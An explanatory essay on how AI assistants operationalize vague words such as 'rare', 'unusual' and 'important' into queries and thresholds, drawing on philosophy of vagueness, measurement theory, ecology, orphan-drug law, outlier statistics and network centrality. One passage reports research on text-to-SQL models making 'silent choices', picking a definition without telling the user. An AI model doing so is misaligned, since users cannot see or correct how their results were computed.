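# How AI Models Turn Vague Everyday Concepts into Metrics

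## Vague words, concepts and measurements

Operationalization means turning a concept into a procedure that yields a number, a ranking or a yes/no label. A school operationalizes "good at mathematics" when it sets an exam and a pass mark, and a bank operationalizes "suspicious payment" when it writes a rule for which transfers to hold for review. People used to do this work themselves or hire an analyst. Many now ask an AI assistant, which writes the code or database query and often also chooses the definition.

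Take a user who keeps a log of wildlife sightings. Each row holds a species, a date, a place, the name of the observer and a count of animals. The user asks an assistant for a web page that shows the log and flags the rare species. Most of the job is routine, since reading a file, laying out a table and colouring a row require no view about wildlife. The filter does require one. In SQL, the language in which most databases take their queries, it might look like this:

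```
SELECT species FROM sightings
GROUP BY species HAVING COUNT(*) < 5;
```

This query would run immediately. It defines a species as rare if the species appears in fewer than five rows of this log. The user mentioned neither rows nor the number five, but the assistant had to choose both because a computer needs a quantity and a value to compare it with. Another assistant might have added up animals instead of rows, or looked up each species in a list of endangered wildlife, and its code would have looked just as finished.

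### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which can be an animal or a piece of baseball equipment. A vague word may have a single meaning, but it has borderline cases and no fixed cut-off for when it applies. "Bald" is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and a dictionary definition does not settle these cases. Underspecification is missing information. If a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says he is going to visit one of them, none of his words are ambiguous, but his listener still does not know which city he is going to.

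A word can be both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after a reader settles on emotional harm, there are many cases where nobody can say whether the word applies.

The sightings request has all of these problems. "Rare" is ambiguous because it could mean that people seldom see the species or that few of the animals are left, and a species can easily fit one meaning but not the other. For example, a common moth that flies at night may appear once in a log of daytime walks, while an endangered bird visits the same feeder every morning. Even if the user means "seldom seen", the word is still vague, because no particular number of sightings marks the point where a species stops being rare. The request also doesn't specify a region or period, although "rare" normally applies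 to a particular place and time. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) has a category for such gaps, in which an expression lacks a component that people expect with it. It has another for an undetermined level of detail, which it separates from vagueness because the candidate levels are definite. A county and a country are two distinct options, for instance, whereas the possible cut-offs for "seldom" form a continuous range.

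These differences affect what an assistant can learn by asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can resolve an ambiguity without leaving ordinary usage. Someone who says "child" can explain that she meant a young person and not somebody's offspring. But she cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it; her listeners would take that as a new use for a special purpose. Similarly, the owner of the log can probably say at once which sense of "rare" she meant and which county she cares about. But if the assistant asks how many sightings make a species rare, she may not have had a number in mind and would have to choose one then.

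Much of the evidence on how language models handle such requests comes from text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a database query. Researchers can run a model's query and compare its result with that of a reference query, which makes errors and disagreements easy to count.

Papers in this field use "ambiguity" and related terms differently. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, separates phrases with a finite list of readings from phrases with an unbounded range of them, such as "high transaction amount", but uses "ambiguity" for both. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) applies "underspecified" to any question with several plausible interpretations and "ambiguity" to each unresolved piece of information. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) classes "find elderly people" with no age threshold as an ambiguity of intent. *ABISS*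 (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) makes vagueness a separate category of ambiguity, with "List recent courses" as the example. It defines a question as ambiguous if two or more non-equivalent queries correctly answer it, given the database and any background knowledge. Under this definition, even "What are my courses?" is ambiguous, though only the user's identity is missing, because each possible user gives a different valid query. Two papers that report a success rate on "ambiguous questions" may therefore have tested rather different mixes of questions.

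Unlike a purely linguistic definition, the counting definition reflects the fact that the data help determine how much a request leaves open. "New York" can be a city or a state, but as Hu and colleagues note, it has one reading in a database with only a city column. A precise phrase can also have several readings if it fits several overlapping columns. If the wildlife log had a column for conservation status, the "endangered" sense of "rare" would be an obvious candidate for the filter. Without that column, the assistant would have to get the information from elsewhere.

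A decision is an open choice, whatever its source, if the request leaves more than one defensible definition. A definition is defensible if a competent speaker or analyst could reasonably have meant it by the request. A definition that flags species whose names start with R is not defensible, so avoiding it is not a choice worth reporting.

### Scale, comparison class and standard

"Tall", "old", "expensive" and "rare" are gradable adjectives: one thing can be taller or rarer than another. Linguists commonly analyse them in terms of measurement. In the version that DeVault and Stone (2004), in *Interpreting Vague Utterances in Context*, adopt, the adjective comes with a function that maps each thing to a degree on a scale. For "tall" the scale is height. The sentence "Anna is tall" is true if Anna's height exceeds a standard, a threshold on that scale which the context supplies:

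height(Anna) > standard(context)

"Tall" means having a height above some standard, but the word doesn't specify that standard. "Taller than 173 cm" sets it at 173 cm. "Anna is taller than Ben" needs no standard because it compares two heights directly. For the same reason, a page that sorted the species from rarest to most common would need a scale of rarity but no cut-off.

Speakers often work out the standard for a word like "tall" from a comparison class, the group they compare a thing with. A height of 150 cm is tall for an eight-year-old and short for a professional basketball player. Naming the class removes much of the uncertainty, but the word remains vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even "tall for an eighteenth century French man" has borderline cases.

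Linguists disagree about how the standard arises. DeVault and Stone deny that grammar supplies a comparison class, and they built a program without one, FIGLET, which draws faces from typed English instructions. When the screen shows two squares and the user types "Make the small square a circle", general knowledge about the size of squares doesn't help. FIGLET instead looks for a standard that lets the sentence pick out exactly one square. Only a standard between the two sizes does that, so the smaller square counts as small even if both are large. For "Make two small circles" on an empty canvas, the candidate standards are the default sizes of an eye, a mouth and a head. The eye's size allows one interpretation, the mouth's three and the head's six, so FIGLET uses the eye's.

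FIGLET shows that context can sometimes settle a vague word by a rule that anyone can inspect. Its task made this much easier, however, because a face has few parts and "the small square" presupposes that there is only one. The instruction "flag the rare species" makes sense whether two species are flagged or forty, so the same reasoning would leave many possible standards for "rare".

Applied to "rare", the analysis gives a comparison that runs downwards:

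frequency(species, comparison class) < standard(context)

Height is an obvious scale for "tall", but the frequency that "rare" refers to could be a number of records, animals or places, among other things. The comparison class might be every species in a wildlife log or only the birds. Twelve records could be very few for a garden bird and ordinary for an owl. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on vagueness, describes words such as "intelligent" as multidimensional, meaning that people have to select the relevant qualities and weigh them against each other before they can apply a threshold. "Rare" is slightly multidimensional, and "important", when someone asks for a list of important customers, is much more so because spending, loyalty and influence have no common unit.

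### Why an exact cut-off is partly a decision

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and credited to Eubulides of Miletus, shows why nobody can look up the standard for applying a vague word such as "heap". If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away never turns a heap into something else, then taking away 9,999 grains one at a time leaves a single grain that is still a heap, which is false.

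The same argument applies to the wildlife log. In a log of 10,000 rows, a species with one row is rare. One extra row never makes a rare species common. Repeating this step 4,999 times leads to the conclusion that a species with 5,000 rows, half the log, is still rare.

The conclusion is absurd, so the claim about one extra row seems to be the one to reject. In classical logic, rejecting it means that for some exact number *n*, a species with *n* rows is rare and a species with *n* + 1 rows is not. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, accept that this boundary exists and say vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. Many others find that incredible and prefer to revise the logic. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone writing a filter. Whether the boundary doesn't exist or just can't be found, further study of the log or of English won't prove that five is correct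 and six is a mistake.

Some cut-offs for a vague word are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a sharpened definition by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves. A cut-off placed among the borderline cases preserves more ordinary usage than one placed among the clear cases. If the filter flags a sparrow with 900 records as rare in a log where most species have ten, the cut-off is clearly wrong. Competent people may disagree about the borderline cases, and their own position affects where they draw the line. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites research in which 16-year-olds and 50-year-olds had different ideas of who counts as "old".

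The same entry gives a graded answer for "tall", using a threshold that varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a person counts as tall is the probability that the threshold falls below their height: about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. The wildlife page could similarly shade each species by degree, but the user asked for flags. A flag is either on or off, so someone still has to choose the probability at which it goes on. That choice depends partly on how serious each kind of error is for the user. A user who wants to double-check doubtful records might accept many more unnecessary flags than one who wants a short list of highlights.

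### From the word to the number

Political scientists have long had to measure concepts such as democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides this work into four levels, from the concept to the number. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to the evaluation of AI systems and renames some of the levels. The scheme fits the sightings request well.

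| Level | What it contains | Sightings request |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The broad range of meanings that people attach to the word | Seldom seen, few left alive, confined to a small area, surprising in this place |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition | A bird species is rare here if observers recorded it on fewer than five different days in the past three years |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that applies the definition | A query that selects birds and dates, merges variant spellings and counts distinct days per species |
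| Measurements | The results | Hoopoe: 2 days, flag. Robin: 310 days, no flag |

Wallach and colleagues describe four processes. Systematization turns the background concept into a definition. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, though researchers often use the word for the whole process of getting from concept to procedure. Application means running the instrument on data. Interrogation means going back up the levels to check whether the results and the instrument are valid. In an assistant's work, the instrument is usually a metric, meaning a rule, query, score or judging prompt. A metric's construct validity is how well it measures the intended concept.

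The levels help locate a fault. Suppose the finished page flags a "robbin" because somebody once misspelled "robin" and the query treated it as a new species. The definition is fine, but the query needs fixing. If the page instead flags an owl that calls from the nearby wood every night but that hardly anyone stays up to record, the query did what the definition required. If the user wanted to know which birds are scarce in the area, the definition is wrong, and debugging the query won't help. Adcock and Collier insist on keeping these two kinds of dispute apart.

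They also explain that the first step allows more freedom for some concepts than for others. Almost everyone defines "triangle" the same way, while "democracy" has many rival definitions. The shared meanings of "democracy" still rule out most possible definitions, so the researcher has a real but limited choice. Adcock and Collier warn against defending that choice by insisting on what the concept "really" means. It is better to tie the definition to the purpose of the research. The wildlife page also has a purpose, even if the user has not yet mentioned it.

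An assistant that goes straight from "rare" to a line of SQL skips the systematized concept. Wallach and colleagues find that human researchers do the same in much of machine learning. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the paid workers who helped build them had to rely on their own ideas about, for instance, whether a factually true generalization counts as one.

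Writing code first can be a reasonable way to work. Both versions of the framework allow for revision, and a user may discover what she meant by looking at a list of flagged birds. But she can correct a definition only if she can see it. If it exists only inside a query, she has to read SQL to reconstruct it, and people often turn to an assistant because they don't read SQL.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) points out that the danger for such users is a query that runs and returns a plausible number calculated in a way they did not intend. A query that fails is safe, because the error is visible. The paper's example is a request for "the average rental price per day" for a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price by the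 average duration, $6 by four days, gives $1.50. Both calculations are defensible, and the request does not settle which one to use. The paper calls it a silent choice when a model picks one without telling the user. A check for faulty SQL will not catch this, because the SQL is correct for one of the two meanings.

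## What has to be decided to define rare, unusual and important

The two averages in the rental example differ in one decision, whether to divide before or after averaging. A filter for "rare" requires at least seven, and the short query for the wildlife log includes a choice for each.

| Decision | Question | Answer in the query with `COUNT(*) < 5` |
|---|---|---|
| Property measured | Rare in what respect? | How often people recorded the species |
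| Unit counted | What adds one to the count? | A row of the log |
| Comparison class | Among which things or records? | This user's log, with all kinds of animals together |
| Time window | Over what period? | The whole log, however long it is |
| Aggregation | How do many values become one? | A plain total for each species |
| Cut-off | Where does the word start to apply? | Below five |
| Ties and missing data | What happens to equal, blank or absent values? | Equal totals get the same answer, and a species with no rows never appears |

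Researchers who catalogue what people leave out of data requests have arrived at similar lists. *FlinkEval* (2026), a set of test questions for databases that process live streams of data, includes time windows, ranking, aggregation and business metrics among the omissions. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) covers counting across documents, where somebody has to decide whether the unit is a paper, a section of a paper or one run of an experiment, and whether an entity with two names counts once or twice. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) separates the procedure, such as the choice of an average, from the data. It also has a category for how time should structure an analysis, since a total for three years and a breakdown by year can use the same rows.

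Some of the decisions depend on each other. Fewer than five rows is a stricter standard in a log that covers ten years than in one that covers a month. A species can also lose its flag simply because the user has added more sightings to the log.

When each species has several values, whether it counts as rare can depend on how those values are combined. Suppose a winter visitor has 0, 0 and 12 rows in three successive winters (invented figures). The total is 12, the mean is 4 per winter, the median is 0 and the maximum is 12. With a cut-off of five, the species is rare by the mean and the median but not by the total or the maximum. Naturalists are familiar with birds that turn up in large numbers every few years, so the definition of "rare" has to specify how an assistant should treat them.

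Ties and missing data can change what the user sees. If she asks for the ten rarest species and fourteen species have one row each, a query that stops after ten results will drop four of them, and which four may depend on the order in which the database reads its rows. If some rows have no species name, SQL groups the blanks together, and the page could flag that group as a rare species. A species that she has never seen has no rows to count, so the query cannot flag it, although it may be the rarest in the area. The log probably also omits walks on which she saw nothing worth writing down. Without them, nobody can tell whether a month with no sightings of an animal means that it was scarce or that she stayed at home.

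### Rare

Suppose the user has records of three bird species. She can also use county checklists, in which birdwatchers list every species they identified on an outing, and a national atlas that divides the country into ten-kilometre squares. All the figures are invented.

| Species | Entries in her log | Share of county checklists | National grid squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 2,000 |
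| B | 12 | 0.5% | 900 |
| C | 9 | 8% | 14 |

Species A is the rarest in her log, B is the rarest in the county and C is the rarest in the country. All three can be true. A might be common on open farmland, where she seldom walks. B might be widespread elsewhere but barely reach this county, where one pair nests beside her house. C might live in only a few marshes, most of them nearby. A is the right answer if she wants to know what is new to her. A county expert would want to check records of B, and a conservation group would probably ask about C.

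A more mathematical measure doesn't remove the choice. Surprisal, a quantity from information theory, expresses how unexpected an event is:

surprisal = −log₂(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability of the event, and the result is in bits. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If *p* is the share of county checklists with the species, A scores 1.7 bits, B 7.6 and C 3.6. Finding B on a randomly chosen checklist is more surprising than getting seven heads in a row from a fair coin, but less surprising than getting eight. Surprisal always ranks species in the reverse order of their shares, so it adds a convenient scale but no new information about which species is rare. A species on no checklist needs special treatment because the formula gives infinity.

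Which of the three scores highest still depends on the choice of *p*. According to Pantheon's *NR*, an entry in an online guide to British invertebrates, 2,853 ten-kilometre squares overlap with Great Britain. If the invented atlas covers the same number and *p* is the share of squares, A scores 0.5 bits, B 1.7 and C 7.7. This reverses the order of B and C, although the formula is the same.

The same entry defines "Nationally Rare" species in Britain as native species recorded in 1 to 15 of those squares, so C would qualify. Only records from the modern recording period count, and recorders must believe that the species breeds in the square, which excludes stray visitors. There must also be reasonable confidence that exhaustive recording would not find the species in more than 15 squares. This last condition relies on expert judgement to account for missing data. The next category, "Nationally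 Scarce", covers 16 to 100 squares, according to Pantheon's *NS*.

An older British category, described in NBN Atlas' *Nationally Notable A* (2022), used larger areas for groups with less data. It covers uncommon species found in 30 or fewer squares or, for less well-recorded groups, in seven or fewer vice-counties, which are much larger than the squares. When few people look for a group of insects, many squares are blank because nobody has searched them, and counting by larger areas makes those blanks less misleading.

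#### Seven forms of rarity

The number of occupied squares measures how widely a species is spread, but not how many individuals live in each square or how restricted the species is to particular habitats. In *Seven forms of rarity*, Rabinowitz (1981) treated these as three separate properties of a plant species: geographic range, local population size and habitat specificity. She divided each into two levels, which gives eight combinations. Only the combination of a wide range, large populations somewhere and several habitats describes a common species.

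| Range | Habitats | Local populations | Rabinowitz's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Several | Large somewhere | *Chenopodium album*, a weed (common) |
| Wide | Several | Always small | *Setaria geniculata*, a grass |
| Wide | Specific | Large somewhere | *Rhizophora mangle*, a mangrove |
| Wide | Specific | Always small | *Taxus canadensis*, a yew |
| Narrow | Several | Large somewhere | *Cupressus pygmaea*, a dwarf conifer |
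| Narrow | Several | Always small | None (perhaps non-existent) |
| Narrow | Specific | Large somewhere | *Shortia galacifolia*, a mountain wildflower |
| Narrow | Specific | Always small | *Torreya taxifolia*, a conifer |

Mangroves can dominate a calm tropical shore, yet they are rare in the sense that they grow in few other kinds of places. The sparse grass grows over a huge area and in many habitats but is not abundant anywhere. Rabinowitz remarks that botanists know such plants well but can never find one to show a visitor, and that these species almost never appear on lists of threatened plants. A filter that uses a conservation list to identify rare species would therefore tend to miss this form of rarity, one of the seven she describes.

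Rabinowitz did not say how small a range has to be to count as narrow. She pointed out that she had no practical constraints, since nobody required her to draw up a list of species or satisfy a law. Researchers who apply her scheme to real data have to set cutoffs, and they set them in different ways. *What is left in miombo woodlands?*, a study of African trees, used fixed values, such as 10% for the boundary between a narrow and a wide range. *Bridging Knowledge and Data Gaps in Odonata Rarity*, on dragonflies and damselflies in South Korea, split the species at the median range and the median population size. With a median, about half of the species have a "narrow" range, however widespread they all are.

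A cut-off for rarity can be relative or absolute. *Species Rarity* (Flather and Sieg, 2007) reports that ecologists often define rare species as a fixed share of all the species under study, and that a common recommendation is the lowest 25%. Such a rule adapts to any dataset, but it cannot show whether rarity is becoming more common. If every species lost half its population, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the list of rare species. An absolute rule, such as fewer than one tree per hectare, would show the loss. Both kinds of rule are open to the criticism that the exact number has no objective ecological justification.

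Flather and Sieg also give a reason to think that the choice of property matters less than it appears from Rabinowitz's table. Species with wider ranges tend to be more abundant where they live, so a list based on range and a list based on abundance may largely overlap. An ecologist with systematic surveys can therefore skip the laborious work of counting individuals. The owner of a wildlife log can rely on this overlap less, because her records depend on where she walks, when she gets up and which birds she can identify.

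Even in systematic surveys, the results can depend heavily on the geographic scale. *Use of Arthropod Rarity for Area Prioritisation* examined insects and related animals in the Azores, a group of Atlantic islands. About 9% of species were both abundant and geographically restricted if "restricted" meant living on a single island, and about 29% were if it meant living only in the Azores.

#### Rare diseases

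The American law on drugs for rare diseases originally covered any disease that "occurs so infrequently" that a company could not expect to recover the cost of a drug from US sales. In 1984 Congress replaced those words with a definition that includes a number. Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, a disease is now rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A disease that affects more people can still be "rare" if there is no reasonable expectation of recovering the cost of the drug.

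The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000) uses a rate. A drug can qualify for special support, known as orphan status, if it treats a condition that affects no more than five in 10,000 people in the EU. The condition must also be life-threatening or chronically debilitating, which the American definition does not require. Like the American law, the regulation has an alternative economic test for drugs that would not otherwise pay for themselves. RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) reports that new EU legislation on medicines will enter into force on 23 December 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Getting ready for the EU pharma package*, includes the same limit of five in 10,000.

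A limit set as a count becomes stricter as the population grows, while a limit set as a rate does not. The American definition of a rare disease uses a count of 200,000 people. That was about 8.5 in every 10,000 people in 1984, when the US population was about 236 million. It is about 6 in 10,000 now that the population is around 340 million.

Other countries are stricter still. *A Review of Rare Disease Policies and Orphan Drug Reimbursement Systems* gives limits of one in 10,000 for Russia and one in 100,000 for Turkey. A condition that affects three in 10,000 people is therefore within the EU's limit but 30 times as common as Turkey's allows. In *Global insight into rare disease and orphan drug definitions*, Abozaid, Kerr and colleagues (2025) extracted 209 distinct definitions of rare diseases, orphan drugs and their "ultra-rare" subtypes from 93 articles. Countries disagree less about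 the limit than this total suggests. An earlier search, summarized in *The role of public health in rare diseases*, found limits from 5 to 76 cases per 100,000 people, but 21 of the 32 countries in it used limits between 40 and 50.

Whether a disease counts as rare can depend as much on how diseases are divided as on the limit on how many people can have one. If doctors divide a common cancer by a biomarker, a measurable biological sign such as a mutation, each subgroup may be small enough to count as a rare disease. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* covers 814 orphan approvals in the United States between 2011 and 2023. Only 29% also had European authorization with orphan status, while 38% had authorization without it and 33% had none. The study attributes many cases in the 38% to regulatory differences, particularly over biomarker subgroups and the EU's requirement that a drug offer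 a significant benefit over existing treatments. It suggests that companies may often have had commercial reasons for not launching the 33% in Europe, so the figures do not measure disagreement about rarity alone.

These laws seem meant to direct money towards neglected patients rather than to describe how frequent diseases are, since they admit drugs on economic grounds and, in the EU, require the disease to be serious. *Operational description of rare diseases* notes that governments often set prevalence limits to prompt a particular policy response, such as more research or less inequality between ethnic groups. A student who wants to label the rare diseases in a spreadsheet could reasonably use one of these limits, but it would be a definition made for a different purpose.

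### Unusual

"Unusual" is more complicated to define because the baseline of ordinary cases comes from the same data as the unusual ones. Suppose a user asks an assistant to flag the unusual withdrawals from an account with these ten withdrawals, again invented: 20, 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 400 and 450.

A fixed limit of 10,000 flags none of these withdrawals. Such a limit is easy to explain and stays the same when the customer's habits change. A bank might have one because a regulator wants large transactions reported. But it would identify withdrawals that are large for any customer, and the user presumably wanted those that are unusual for this one.

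Another common rule flags anything more than two standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. Here the mean is 120 and the standard deviation is about 162, which gives this limit:

120 + 2 × 161.7 = 443

The rule flags 450 and passes 400, although the two withdrawals are close together and both are far larger than the rest.

A third rule replaces the mean with the median, the middle value, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The median withdrawal is 50. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 350 and 400, and their median is 10. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. With a limit of three scaled MADs above the median, the calculation is:

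50 + 3 × 14.8 = 94

This rule flags both 400 and 450.

The second rule misses 400 because the large withdrawals raise the limit used to detect them. They increase the mean, and they increase the standard deviation even more because it uses squared distances. Statisticians call this masking. Without the 450, the limit for the remaining nine withdrawals would fall from 443 to 322, and the rule would flag 400. If the 450 were 4,500, the limit would rise to about 3,300, and 400 would lie below the mean. That change would not affect the median or the MAD, which depend on the middle of the list.

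Raising the second rule's threshold to three standard deviations would make it useless here, because in a list of ten numbers no value can lie more than 9/√10, or about 2.85, standard deviations from the mean. An assistant could run this rule on ten withdrawals and report that it found nothing unusual, and the user could not tell from the report that the rule was incapable of finding anything.

Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023), in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*, describe the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. An analyst who knew what normal data looked like could easily find the outliers, but to work out what is normal, she first needs to leave the outliers out. Rules based on medians avoid this problem as long as most of the data are ordinary. However, many equal values can make the third rule too sensitive, though they hardly affect the second. If a customer takes out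 exactly 50 on six occasions out of ten, the MAD is zero and the third rule flags a withdrawal of 51.

All three rules flag single amounts that are too high, but withdrawals can be unusual in other ways. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021) describes a widely used division of anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a single case that deviates from the rest of the data, like the withdrawal of 450. A contextual anomaly looks normal on its own but is unusual in its circumstances. The paper's example is a temperature that would be ordinary in winter but is low for summer. Another would be a withdrawal of 50 in a country that the customer has never visited. A collective anomaly is a set of related cases that is unusual as a group, such as eight withdrawals of 40 within ten minutes, even if the customer often takes out 40.

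No cut-off on the amount would find the last two withdrawals. The assistant needs the place and time of each withdrawal, and it has to decide which circumstances count as context. If the customer withdraws about 400 for rent at the start of every month, though, neither of the large amounts is unusual, and it would be unusual for a month to pass without one.

*On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) tries to make the concept less dependent on such judgements. It defines anomalies only by properties of the data, without domain knowledge or an analyst's arbitrary decisions, and describes the results as deviant regardless of the problem at hand. A program can therefore find deviations without being told what they are for. But the review lists 63 subtypes of anomaly, and a large table of transactions will probably contain many of them. A user who asks for unusual payments because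 she suspects fraud doesn't want every rare combination of currency and branch. The review also warns that an algorithm's design sometimes hides a definition of anomalies. An assistant that calls a ready-made anomaly detector has therefore still chosen a definition, and reading the code may not reveal which one.

### Important

"Important" doesn't specify which property to measure, and the candidate properties can differ greatly, as a simple network (also invented) shows. Two groups have four people each, and within each group everybody knows everybody else. The groups have no direct contact. A ninth person, the go-between, knows one member of each group and nobody else. Those two members are the contact members in the table below.

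| Measure | Go-between | Each contact member | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Betweenness | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Total steps to everyone else (fewer is better) | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Eigenvector score (highest set to 1) | 0.63 | 1 | 0.85 |

The go-between has the fewest contacts but the highest betweenness, which is the number of pairs of other people whose shortest chain of acquaintances runs through a given person. Every chain from one group to the other passes through the go-between, who therefore scores 4 × 4 = 16. A contact member connects three friends with five people outside the group (the go-between and the four members of the other group) and scores 3 × 5 = 15. Everyone else scores zero, because people within a group know each other directly.

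The other two measures also give conflicting rankings. Closeness is higher for people who can reach everyone in few steps, and it puts the go-between first by a small margin. Eigenvector centrality is higher for people whose contacts also score highly, and it puts the go-between last again.

Network scientists call such scores centrality measures. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) traces the formal definitions of contact counts, closeness and betweenness to Freeman's work in the 1970s and credits Bonacich with the later eigenvector measure. Hundreds of measures exist, and researchers introduce more than forty new ones each year. The catalogue treats each as a model of one aspect of importance and concludes that none captures importance in general.

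The choice of score depends on what the user wants to know. Counting contacts is enough if she wants to invite the person with the most acquaintances. Betweenness is more useful if she worries that the two groups might lose touch, because it picks out the people whose departure would divide the network. She also has to decide how many names she wants. A list of one would contain only the go-between, who scores 16, but the two contact members score 15 each, and the network would also break apart if either of them left. Betweenness counts only the shortest chains between people, which may suit a message with a known addressee better than gossip, which can spread by any route.

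The same problem arises when ranking customers, even though no network is involved. One customer may have spent the most last year, another may have bought something every month for a decade, and a third may have recommended the company to twenty others. A manager deciding whom to call first during a service failure might want the customers who would suffer most, who could be small firms that depend on the product. A manager planning next year's budget would look at expected revenue. Both could ask for "our most important customers" from the same table of customer data.

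Whether something is important always depends on the purpose, and the data doesn't contain the purpose. More columns would give the assistant more possible measures of importance but no basis for choosing among them. Even a column called "key account" only records what somebody at the company once considered important, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the current request.

### Which decisions need the user

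An assistant can settle some of the seven decisions from the data, without asking the user. It can inspect the log and find that two species names are spellings of the same one, that a row appears twice because of an import error, or that the records begin in March. It can also find that a decision makes no difference. In the list of withdrawals, any limit from 60 up to just below 400, including 94, flags the same two amounts. The three bird species are different, because each column ranks them in a different order and no cut-off can reconcile the rankings.

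Convention can settle choices for which people mainly need a reasonable and familiar value, such as the factor of 1.4826 for the MAD or, at least among ecologists, the lowest 25% for rare species. An outside rule has more authority where it applies. A company seeking orphan status in the United States has to use the figure of 200,000, and anyone compiling a list of Nationally Rare insects has to count ten-kilometre squares. Such a rule can fix the unit, the period, the cut-off and part of the treatment of missing data at once. That doesn't make it the right rule for the wildlife page, where the user may never have thought about the rest of the country.

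The user mainly has to decide the property and the comparison class. Nothing in the log or the atlas can show whether "rare" should mean new to her, scarce in the county or scarce in the country. The cut-off also depends on her purpose when cases lie close together. The other decisions can depend on either the data or her purpose. Counting, for example, is a question about the data when a row is duplicated, but whether a flock of thirty birds is one sighting or thirty depends on what she wants to know.

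She doesn't have to state her purpose as a definition or mention rows, percentages or bits. If she says she wants to send surprising records to the county's bird recorder for checking, the comparison class is the county and the property is the chance of finding a species there. Of the three birds, the page should then flag B first.

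## How a language model settles the scale and the number

If the user doesn't state a purpose, the assistant still has to flag something. A language model can settle the definition in two ways. It can write a rule in code, such as the short SQL query for the wildlife log, which the computer then applies to every species. Or it can judge each item itself, in which case the program is little more than a loop around a prompt:

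```
for row in sightings:
    row.flag = ask_model("Is this species rare?", row)
```

*From Interpretation to Compilation* (Dong and Wang, 2026) calls the loop "interpretation" and the written rule "compilation", after the two ways of running a computer program.

The choice between the query and the loop can change what "rare" means before anyone picks a cut-off. The query counts rows, so it flags species that seldom appear in this log. The loop gives the model one row at a time, such as a hoopoe with a date and a village. The model can't count the other hoopoes, so it has to rely on general knowledge about the bird, and its flag means something like "rare in this country" rather than rare in this log. The query would flag a common moth with one record, but the loop probably wouldn't.

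A program can put many items into one prompt so that the model can compare them, or it can give each item its own prompt. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026) tests both arrangements. When models had to pick out the tables that fit a condition, they scored between 0.92 and 0.94 with all the candidates in one prompt, and between 0.61 and 0.65 with one candidate per prompt. According to the paper, this is because relevance often depends on the alternatives. When the task was to pick out rows, some models did better with one row per prompt, but GPT-5 did not.

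### What the user can inspect and repeat

Dong and Wang give an example of a rule that a model might write for "beginner-friendly courses related to machine learning". It accepts a course if the difficulty column contains "beginner" and the title or subject contains a term from a list, such as "Deep Learning" or "ML". Anyone who reads code can see that the rule would also accept a beginner's HTML course, because "HTML" contains "ML". A model that judged each course by its title would be unlikely to make that mistake, but if it misjudged a course, there would be no line of code to correct.

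The prompt for such a rule gives the model the condition and the column names, and instructs it to return only code. SemBaker, the engine in a later paper that shares the title *From Interpretation to Compilation* (2026), uses a similar prompt for filters, which also rules out explanations. Dong and Wang suggest that a filter for "popular courses" might be a threshold on the course rating. Rating is a debatable choice, since a course can be rated highly by eleven students without being popular. The threshold would also be a guess, because their filter prompt contains no values from the table to show whether ratings go up to five or a hundred.

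Dong and Wang ran 100 filter conditions both ways with the same model, GPT-5 mini, to see how closely the routes agree. The code gave the same answer as the row-by-row judge for 91% of rows. Most disagreements were over rows that the judge accepted and the code rejected. The comparison has no independent answer key, so it doesn't measure how often either method is right.

Most evidence on repeatability comes from research on grading. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write Python programs that grade search results. Each program runs fixed checks on a passage, such as whether it is on topic and contains an exact answer, and a formula turns the results into a grade from 0 to 3. The programs give the same grades on every run, and writing them costs between $0.17 and $0.49 per search topic. On three test collections, their grades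 matched those of trained human assessors about as closely as Claude Sonnet 5.5's did when it read the passages itself.

One of these programs grades passages for the query "when was the salvation army founded". The grading guidelines reserve the top grade for passages "dedicated" to the query but give no number for this, so the model had to invent a cut-off, just as it would for "rare". The program requires, among other things, that less than 45% of the passage is unrelated text, but a reader can find this number in the program and change it.

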